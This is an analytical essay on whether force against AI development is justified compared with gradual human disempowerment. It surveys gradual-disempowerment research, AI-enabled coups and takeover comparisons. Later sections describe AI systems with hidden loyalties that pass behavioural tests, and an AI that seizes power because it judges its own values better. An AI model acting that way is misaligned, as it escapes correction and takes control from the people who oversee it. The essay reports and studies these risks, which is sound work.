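# Whether resisting AI by force is justified compared with accepting gradual loss of human control

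## The choices being compared

Whether people may use force to keep artificial intelligence from ending human control is a question in applied ethics. The answer draws on the ethics of self-defence and war, and depends largely on forecasts about the technology and on what political violence has achieved. The alternative to force is to accept a gradual loss of control, in which nobody seizes power but people lose their say over the economy and the state, over years or decades, to AI that does the work better.

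In late 2026 AI systems can work for long stretches without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models succeed 50% of the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows development, at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That would be a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

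### What people could do

Control can pass to AI gradually without anyone deciding that it should, and few writers explicitly recommend this. People more often accept it because they doubt the danger or think the benefits are worth the risk. In *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), for example, the economics writer James Pethokoukis took the hopeful view, arguing that America needs the growth AI could bring and should keep its nerve, since frightened people make rash mistakes.

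Private violence is force used against people or property by individuals or groups without legal authority. In April 2026, for example, federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the attack in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

A mass revolt would also begin without legal authority. But it would involve more people than a cell does, and if they won, they could write the laws afterwards.

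States can also use or threaten force under known rules, so that people can foresee it and avoid it. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If a country built a datacentre outside the treaty and diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons.

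Finally, a government can halt or slow AI through ordinary legislation. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include a system that only matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

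A legal halt still relies on force. A company director who ignored the Sanders–Casar ban would face police and prison, much as a government that ignored Yudkowsky's treaty would face an airstrike. The two proposals differ in whom the state has to coerce. Courts and police deal with residents every day, whereas coercing another country risks war. The bill would do less abroad than at home, committing the United States only to seek international agreements and use export controls.

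### Where it could lead

Six outcomes recur in the debate.

- Extinction. AI that nobody can control kills everyone. In 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put this risk beside pandemics and nuclear war, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalled. Others are unpersuaded. A reviewer for Lawfare judged the extinction thesis of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares unproven, because it hangs on three open questions.
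- Gradual disempowerment. People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made them necessary.
- Human takeover. One person or a small group uses AI to seize a country or the world.
- War. States fight over who may build advanced AI, or over a ban that one of them has broken.
- A lasting ban. Humanity gives up superintelligence for good, along with whatever it might have brought.
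- A good future with AI. Hopes here run from better hospitals and an end to poverty to the settlement of other planets.

These outcomes can overlap. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live long and pleasant lives while machine minds make every important decision, and readers disagree about whether that is a good future or a comfortable form of disempowerment. Some outcomes may also be impossible for the people living under them to reverse, which is usually called lock-in. Extinction is the clearest example, but a dictatorship with AI police might also qualify, and so might a ban with strong enough enforcement.

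Each course of action could have several outcomes. Inaction could end in extinction, disempowerment, or rule by whoever owns the best models, or it could turn out very well. A treaty backed by the threat of missile strikes could produce the lasting ban its supporters want or the war they hope to deter, and whoever supervises the world's remaining AI chips would also hold a good deal of power. Someone who throws a bomb might change only the public's opinion of people who worry about AI. People who agree on how bad each outcome would be can therefore still choose differently because they disagree about the odds.

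### The "Butlerian Jihad"

Violent rejection of AI, meaning a campaign or revolt that tries to end advanced AI by force, is nicknamed the "Butlerian Jihad", after a war in the backstory of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Herbert's glossary, as reproduced by the Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, defines the war as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The novel's characters live without computers because their ancestors fought this war, which left a religious commandment against building any machine that resembles a human mind.

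Herbert may have taken the name from the English writer Samuel Butler, who sent a half-joking letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863. Butler reasoned that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule. He then gave two responses that are still the extremes of the debate. He first suggested that man might well be "better off in his state of domestication" under the machines, as a well-kept horse is. Later in the letter he called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, adding that if readers thought this impossible, that only proved their servitude had begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of one country choose war and, after a series of compromises over the cut-off, destroy all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less.

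The neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel gave the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" a peaceful meaning when GPT-3 was among the best language models. In *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, from his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel complained that people who warn about AI argue in expected values, multiplying the size of a catastrophe by its probability. An opponent can answer every small chance of disaster with a small chance of paradise, so the argument is never settled. Hoel wanted a moral rule instead. He imagined a coin toss that cures one sick person if it lands one way and wipes out humanity if it lands the other. Most people would refuse it at any odds, because they think nobody is entitled to make such a bet. His model was the international rejection of human–animal hybrids, which scientists can make but don't, out of respect for human dignity. Developers would have to show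 that a system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests, and was not conscious in the way people are.

One reader of the essay replied that the sums do not cancel out, because the benefits of AI will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years if humanity waits. That is a fair answer for humanity as a whole, but it is less comforting for people alive now, who would lose out because of the delay.

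Other writers have used the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" for responses ranging from avoiding AI to violent revolt. *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) suggests that people shun generative AI. The journalist Michael Cuenco, in a 2023 magazine essay quoted by Pethokoukis, called for an alliance of everyone who stands to lose from AI and for policy explicitly aimed at preventing human-level AI. Émile P. Torres, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that masses of people would fight a "posthuman elite" in a jihad, violently if necessary, but worded this as a prediction rather than a call to arms. The man whom prosecutors charged over the firebomb at Altman's house used the online alias "Butlerian Jihadist".

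Several writers want people to stop using the metaphor, for different reasons. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, thinks those who use it have misread Herbert. The enemy in *Dune* was a class of people who used machines to dominate everyone else. One character recalls that when people handed over their thinking, it "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". On this reading, the story is closer to a warning about human takeover than about rogue AI. Herbert did not admire the revolt either. In his last *Dune* novel he traced it to "mob motivation", and the society that grew out of it is feudal and stagnant.

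James Poulos objects on religious grounds. In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, he pointed to five centuries of Western wars in which each side thought the struggle so important that any means became holy. He would prefer that people freely switch the machines off. He also noted that in the *Dune* story humanity destroys the Earth to beat its machines, a detail from prequels that Herbert's son co-wrote. None of this is evidence about how a real revolt would go. People have used "Butlerian Jihad" for Hoel's taboo, Cuenco's policy programme and an alleged arson attack, so it is hard to tell from the slogan alone what a given speaker wants done.

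### Force, law and property

People who renounce violence do not always define it the same way. Stop AI, an American protest group, counts attacks on property as violence. Some activists prefer to reserve the word for attacks on people, which are much graver and have no other short name. There are practical reasons for the wider definition. Fires spread, and a building that looked empty may have a guard in it. The law often allows owners to defend their property with some force, so an attack on equipment can become a fight between people. And a public that regards arson as violence will not change its mind because a movement defines the word more narrowly. Most people do not consider graffiti violent. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because shutting down a datacentre remotely injures no one unless something like a hospital depends on it.

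The definition of private violence above covers violence against both people and property, but the moral arguments have to treat the two separately, because killing an engineer requires a stronger justification than wrecking a server.

The line between private and lawful force is also disputed. Yudkowsky grants the libertarian point that governments ultimately collect taxes at gunpoint, but he thinks it matters more to ordinary people that they can learn the rules, pay the tax and avoid violence. Private violence, in his view, comes from an unknown number of sources whose rules nobody can look up. A commenter under his essay agreed that predictable force is valuable but denied that only states supply it. The commenter argued that Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War to defend norms the king was breaking, and that many governments use force capriciously. This is a good objection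 to simply equating state force with lawful force, but it gives little support to a lone attacker, who has neither a parliament nor published rules behind him.

### Who argues for what

Almost no published author defends private violence against AI developers. The argument that developers deserve violence, or that it would be right to stop them by any means, comes mostly from anonymous commenters and from critics who say that believers in AI risk *ought* to reach this conclusion.

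The critics' version starts from the size of the harm. A writer for Dossier argued that if AI might kill everyone, a consistent utilitarian must find ever more extreme responses justified once petitions and lobbying have failed, but conceded that the prominent figures on that side have condemned the violence. The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack on Altman's home the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Activists generally reject violence, with at least one possible exception. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a cofounder of Stop AI who had abandoned the group's commitment to nonviolence said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on Earth.

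The critics' argument needs a second premise, that the violence would reduce the danger. Whether violence would work is a separate question from whether it is morally permitted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers no to both and treats the moral answer as sufficient, writing in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence would not work, partly because he expects this argument to reach readers whom moral appeals don't persuade. He says a desperate person who does something terrible has still not solved the problem, however certain that person is that the problem is real. He also accuses some critics of reasoning backwards by concluding that the belief in extinction is false because it could be used to excuse violence.

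In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that states enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents shortened this to a call for bombing datacentres, which sounds like encouragement of private attacks. He was describing what governments should threaten under a treaty, and one can reject that policy as reckless while recognising that it does not defend private attacks.

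## How people could lose control gradually, and how bad that would be

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control gradually. It describes how people could end up with no influence over what happens even if every AI system does what its owner asked, whereas in most stories about losing control, an AI deceives its makers and then seizes power.

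### Why institutions serve people now

Governments, markets and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. People get some of this deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that institutions cannot run without people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. This pressure is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

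AI that works better and more cheaply than people would remove the pressure to keep people in control, even if nobody intended it. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, and pays no social security contributions for the copy. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop training for it, which makes the machines harder to do without.

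Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. The argument that people could gradually lose control assumes that AI will take over that judgement too, in nearly every kind of work. If large areas of work remain with people, they keep some of their leverage.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. People therefore account for most of the economy's demand and most of its production. If AI replaces their labour, they lose wages, then spending power, and with it their influence over what companies make.

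Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas have needed human believers to survive. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how destructive ideas could become. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep an idea going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, the erratic persona called "Sydney" that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting would then bring out the persona even in another company's model.

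The closest thing to real evidence about how people could lose control of the state comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers and tend to answer to them less. AI profits could let a government rely less on taxpayers in the same way. AI could also let it do without police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd and whose support even a dictator needs. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can apparently survive this kind of revenue, at least while the state still needs people for everything else.

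Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another, for instance by voting for a state income when wages disappear, moves the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who pay no tax and live on state payments lose a source of power over the government, while their dependence gives it power over them. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Limits on AI also cost money, so firms have a reason to get round them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight and faster democratic procedures, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing a gradual loss of control.

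### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but stop making the decisions, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

A made-up example shows relative disempowerment, in which workers lose influence even as they get richer. Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year and pays 60 of that to workers. AI makes the economy 20 times as large, worth 2,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers now earn 120, twice as much as before, but companies that used to get most of their money from people who work for a living now get nearly all of it elsewhere, so they have little reason to care what workers want.

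Suppose that food, housing and energy used to cost those workers 30 of their original 60. If AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until the same necessities cost five times as much, the workers will need 150 but have only 120. Their disempowerment will then have become absolute, because they cannot pay for what they need even though the economy is 20 times its old size.

The other 94% of income goes to whoever owns the machines. If everyone held shares in them, wages could fall to zero and people could still live well. But shares have value only while the state enforces property rights, and the state would no longer depend on the shareholders. People who own a lot at the start can also lose power, as England's landed aristocracy did to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If only a few people own the machines, the outcome starts to resemble a takeover by humans.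 Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI systems end up controlling the money themselves.

Wages may be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, because people still do the tasks that machines can't. They then collapse before automation is complete.

Relative disempowerment could be pleasant. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. The paper's cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists reach wider audiences than ever while their communities remain marginal in states that other people run. Under absolute disempowerment, citizens would live under rules they could not understand, and the state would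 treat human involvement as a source of error to remove.

The authors think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI after human-level systems arrive and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion or war. That figure is one person's judgement. The mechanisms in the paper explain how this could happen, but they don't yield a probability.

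### Whether people would let it happen

In the main published critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts much of this, including that AI could disrupt work, culture and government together. But he disputes that people adopting AI would lead institutions to drift away from them without serious opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as a public that notices what is happening and fights back.

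Workers have often fought back against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. People also tend to resist when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value, which psychologists call reactance. They can also act early, and Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to AI that people merely expect become strong enough to change how it develops.

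He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' warning that the outcome would be "global and permanent". The European Union has strong labour protections and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI will probably spread at different speeds in different places, with different results.

Recent opinion polls are consistent with his view that the public does not stay passive. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in 2026, 57% of Americans opposed building a datacentre in their community.

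Even so, the critique makes a stronger case that the gradual loss of control would be turbulent than that people would stop it. The machine-breakers of the 19th century did not stop mechanization, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. AI would change that, so resistance would probably be most effective early on. Kulveit and colleagues don't model opposition, but they do expect companies to use their growing wealth against it and AI policing to make protest harder. A country that restricts AI might set an example for others, or it might end up poorer and weaker than neighbouring states whose people have already lost their say.

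Jedlička himself allows that some paths end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow.

### When the loss becomes permanent

People often delegate without losing control, so Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and it must permanently lose every realistic means of regaining that influence. People can keep meaningful influence without supervising each decision or understanding every machine if, through their institutions, they can still set the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

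The paper gives these two ideas separate symbols. *H* stands for how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q* is the probability that they will keep or recover that influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. A country under foreign occupation can have a low *H* and a high *Q* if its people have allies and a government in exile. A rich society that runs entirely on AI could have a fairly high *H* today but a falling *Q*, because the people who know how to run things without AI are retiring. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer numbers.

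*Q* can fall long before anyone notices a change in *H*. For example, a hospital that delegates reading scans to AI can take the work back if it keeps enough radiologists to do it. If it has stopped training radiologists, it may be unable to, even though nobody there decided to give up control.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also sees the danger in people losing ways to object. It argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step in a fast process and remove it, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody can contest a decision.

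Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a long period without recovery does not show that recovery is impossible, so anyone who predicts permanent loss of control has to explain why the means of recovery would stay out of reach. Kulveit and colleagues offer part of that explanation. People would try to win back influence by voting, striking, withholding taxes or refusing orders, and most of these depend on people still being needed. This is a good reason to fear permanent loss, but it is theoretical, because nobody has seen what people could do in a society that did not need them.

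### How bad it would be

Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by almost any standard. Opinions divide over the comfortable kind.

If only welfare matters, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, then relative disempowerment is no loss in itself. If AI gives people longer and happier lives than they would have arranged for themselves, resisting it does harm without any benefit. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Someone who cares only about welfare would judge that future mainly by how well the AI treated people.

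Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want people to keep some control, because without it they could do little about being treated badly. People who can vote out a government don't have to be certain in advance that it will treat them well. An AI that cared only about their welfare might not leave them that protection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified welfare goal and no competitors could rationally make human authority ineffective while leaving it formally in place. A goal that counts only welfare would give the AI very little reason not to. If people want to keep the power to overrule AI, they may have to value that power separately from welfare.

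Other people value self-rule for its own sake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a post that Castro quoted that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, that deciding faster does not earn a ruler the right to rule.

Gradual loss of control would mainly take away power that people hold together. Most people have little power over their government individually, because one vote almost never decides a national election and many people live under governments they cannot vote out. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that present institutions are just. But a million citizens together can bring down a government, and even a dictator has to reckon with the people he needs. The loss would be greatest in working democracies and smaller, though still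 real, elsewhere.

Comfortable disempowerment isn't necessarily as bad as death. People under a decent foreign ruler have lost something important, but few would rather be dead. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who would be disappointed by rule by a benevolent AI but considers it "much better than what I actually fear most", which is that everyone dies.

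Writers on existential risk often measure a loss against everything humanity could have become. By that standard, permanent disempowerment belongs in the same category as extinction even if everyone is rich, because people can never again choose their own future. A century of disempowerment followed by recovery does not belong there. Outcomes within the category can still differ enormously in how much suffering and death they involve. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the classification rests on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Some people Teslo has overheard in San Francisco would accept the disappearance of all humans if something better took their place, so they presumably don't think the potential that matters has to be human.

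How bad gradual disempowerment would be therefore depends heavily on whether it is comfortable and whether people can reverse it. A comfortable loss of control is a fairly familiar political problem if people can reverse it. If it is permanent, it is a grave loss to anyone who values self-rule, though possibly no loss to someone who doesn't. Whether such a loss could ever justify killing is a separate question.

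### Whether willing delegation wrongs anyone

Someone who lets an AI choose their investments wrongs nobody, and relying on AI does not always make people less free. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to AI as a problem only when it has effects such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really the person's own.

Some advocates also make a moral case for handing over much more control. They say that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. If the statistics show that it kills fewer people, then people should drive far less, and anyone who insists on driving puts others at risk as well. The argument is strong for cars because anyone can count the accidents, and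 people could take the wheel again if the numbers got worse. If people handed over a whole civilisation, they would have no such simple measure of the harm and could not take back control if things got worse.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were truly good for them. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. She also asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

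Consent is just as hard to find when control passes gradually. An employee uses AI because colleagues do, and a company uses it because its rivals do, but nobody has agreed to the combined effect of these decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that taking part in some areas of culture will eventually require AI, much as dealing with a court already requires a lawyer. If so, people would have no real choice to opt out.

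Even a unanimous vote to hand over control would leave out everyone not yet born. Each generation makes choices for later ones, for example by adopting a constitution, but their descendants can usually amend it. A handover that nobody can undo takes that option away from people who never agreed to it, and if self-rule matters, it wrongs them even if they turn out to be happy. Delegating control is much easier to defend when people keep a working way to take it back.

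It is hard to say who does wrong in the gradual case, because the harm comes from the combined effect of millions of people each making a small and mostly reasonable decision. This is a problem for any argument for defensive force, which normally depends on someone being responsible for the threat.

### Who would accept a handover

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about this in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus. On 18 November OpenAI published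 an adapted version of the lecture on its website as Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

A week later Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus: they expect people to give authority to superintelligent systems safely and without a struggle, and think this would be right in many cases. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions, and also cited public remarks by Amodei. Amodei had said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

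Leaders of rival companies had been arguing against a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. As Castro reported in Newsweek, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story.

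Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe people handing over tasks one at a time, including the tasks of governing, so that their remaining authority means less and less even though nobody hands the government itself to AI. An executive who sincerely opposes rule by AI can still help bring it about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's denial matched his earlier public statements and thought the Axios framing uncharitable. He was harder on the industry as a whole, arguing that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who rejects handover, hopes that AI monitors can keep people in control, but he expects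 people to lose control quickly on the current path.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's own writing and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is higher inside the companies. Her estimate is based on her impression, not a survey, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when her essay appeared. Williams says handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

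Some people sincerely support handing control to AI, but nobody knows how many, and much of the apparent acceptance is closer to resignation. Teslo told The New York Times that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own.

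## Rule by a few people who control AI

AI that makes a state less dependent on its people could also help one person or a small group seize that state. In such a human takeover, the AI does what its controllers want. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought centre in Oxford, and his colleagues published a paper on AI-enabled coups in April 2025. Davidson explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

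### How a small group could seize a country

More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century, though mostly outside mature democracies. People seizing power have always needed helpers, and some coups have failed because soldiers, officials or workers refused to cooperate. If AI does most of their work and obeys whoever controls it, their refusal will no longer stop a coup.

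Davidson describes three routes, which plotters could combine. In a military coup, they take over the existing armed forces by persuading officers or subverting the AI that the forces rely on. They could instead use new technology to build their own armed forces. Or an elected leader could gradually remove the checks on their own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after 40 years of fairly healthy democracy. AI would help such a leader by replacing civil servants who might object.

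Davidson is especially worried about AI companies. Hundreds of people help build a leading model, and any of them might notice and report tampering. Once AI can do the research, one person at the top could give orders that obedient systems would carry out. That person could also have sole access to the strongest models. In Davidson's example, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power would have the equivalent of a million very able people planning how to seize power.

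He finds secret loyalties even more frightening. An AI might appear to respect the law while serving one person. If the first system to automate AI research had such a loyalty, it could build the same loyalty into the models it trained, which governments, armies and businesses would then adopt. A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that developers can already train small-scale demonstrations of secret loyalties that tests of a model's outward behaviour do not detect. It also mentions a case far less serious than a coup, in which a leading model in public use consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

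Competition between companies offers some protection. Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. Davidson doubts this will last. Developing a model costs a lot but serving another customer costs little, which favours monopoly. The first company to automate its research could also turn a small lead into a very large one. Cotra adds that police forces, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other people's AI. Governments would then depend heavily on their AI suppliers.

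In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI that overthrows governments, but his doubts also apply to a company that tries to build a private army. They apply less to a president who already commands a military.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a pseudonymous forum writer, nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. More than half of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve company leaders alone add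 up to only about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the total.

### Conquest by a state

A government with much better AI than its rivals could also extend its rule abroad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how AI could speed up weapons research, disable an enemy's equipment and coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons. The leading state might not have to fight, because a credible threat could make other governments hand over control of important systems.

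Technological leads have produced very one-sided wars, such as the Gulf War of 1991, but no state has come close to ruling the world. Even the British Empire at its peak held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. Nuclear weapons make conquest harder still, though perhaps not forever. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), notes that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Rivals who expected a state to gain a decisive lead might also attack it first.

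If the conquering state were a democracy, its citizens might keep their votes while everyone else lost any say. Conquest counts as a human takeover when only a few people control the conquering state.

### Whether a tyranny could last

A totalitarian regime forces the whole population to serve the state and can do enormous harm quickly. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. But so far, foreign enemies, resistance at home or succession problems have eventually brought such regimes down or forced them to change.

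80,000 Hours argues that AI could help a dictatorship last. AI could give the state a decisive military lead over foreign enemies, and automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organised. Before dying, a dictator could also hand control of the state's weapons and surveillance to an AI instructed to carry on as before. The AI would not age, and its designers could use error correction to keep its goals from drifting.

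In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that how long such a regime survives depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state with free neighbours must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem and any political movement towards world government. An AI successor would keep believing in the system, and a world government would have no rivals to fall behind.

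80,000 Hours puts the chance of totalitarianism that lasts for millennia or for ever below 1%, in what it calls a highly simplified calculation. A regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. This estimate is compatible with nonplus's 23% for rule by a small group, because nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives and that people have learned to control it. The 23% also includes benevolent groups and groups that later give up power.

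### Whether human or AI rule would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, Davidson tentatively leans towards the view that a human dictator would be worse than a rogue AI. A human dictator may seem preferable because a human would at least care about some of the things other people care about.

Davidson's first premise is that people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas current AI systems are generally patient, honest and kind. His second is that this difference comes from what people and AI systems have been rewarded for. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does, because nobody can watch a person constantly or read their thoughts. Developers choose what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor its behaviour and, to some extent,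 its thinking. He therefore expects the average AI to have better values than the average person.

His third premise is that people who would take over the world are unlikely to be average, and many would be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might be sadistic or want revenge, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson allows that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people, but that would not restrain someone who enjoyed it. His last premise is that an AI able to take over would probably be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could also avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

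The main reply, which Davidson sets out himself, is that a takeover by AI would also suggest that the AI has bad values. If developers tried to make it safe and it seized power anyway, their training failed at that and may also have failed to give it good values. People also know much less about what a future AI would value than about what humans value, so the worst cases under AI rule could be far worse than those under human rule.

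A made-up example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose 90 out of 100 people would rule fairly well, scoring 1, and the other 10 would rule badly, scoring −3. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 possible AI systems would rule very well, scoring 4, and the other 20 would rule terribly, scoring −8. The AI systems are better on average, scoring 1.6 against 0.6 for the people. But if only the bad ones of each kind seize power, an AI takeover scores −8 and a human takeover scores −3.

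Davidson answers that good values would not necessarily stop an AI from seizing power, since it might think it could do more good that way. A willingness to accept correction and respect the law would stop it, but developers could fail to instil that even if they succeeded in giving the AI good values. In the example, the terrible group makes up a fifth of all AI systems, and AI takeover is worse than human takeover only if that group makes up more than seven in twelve of the systems that seize power. Nobody knows whether it would be that overrepresented.

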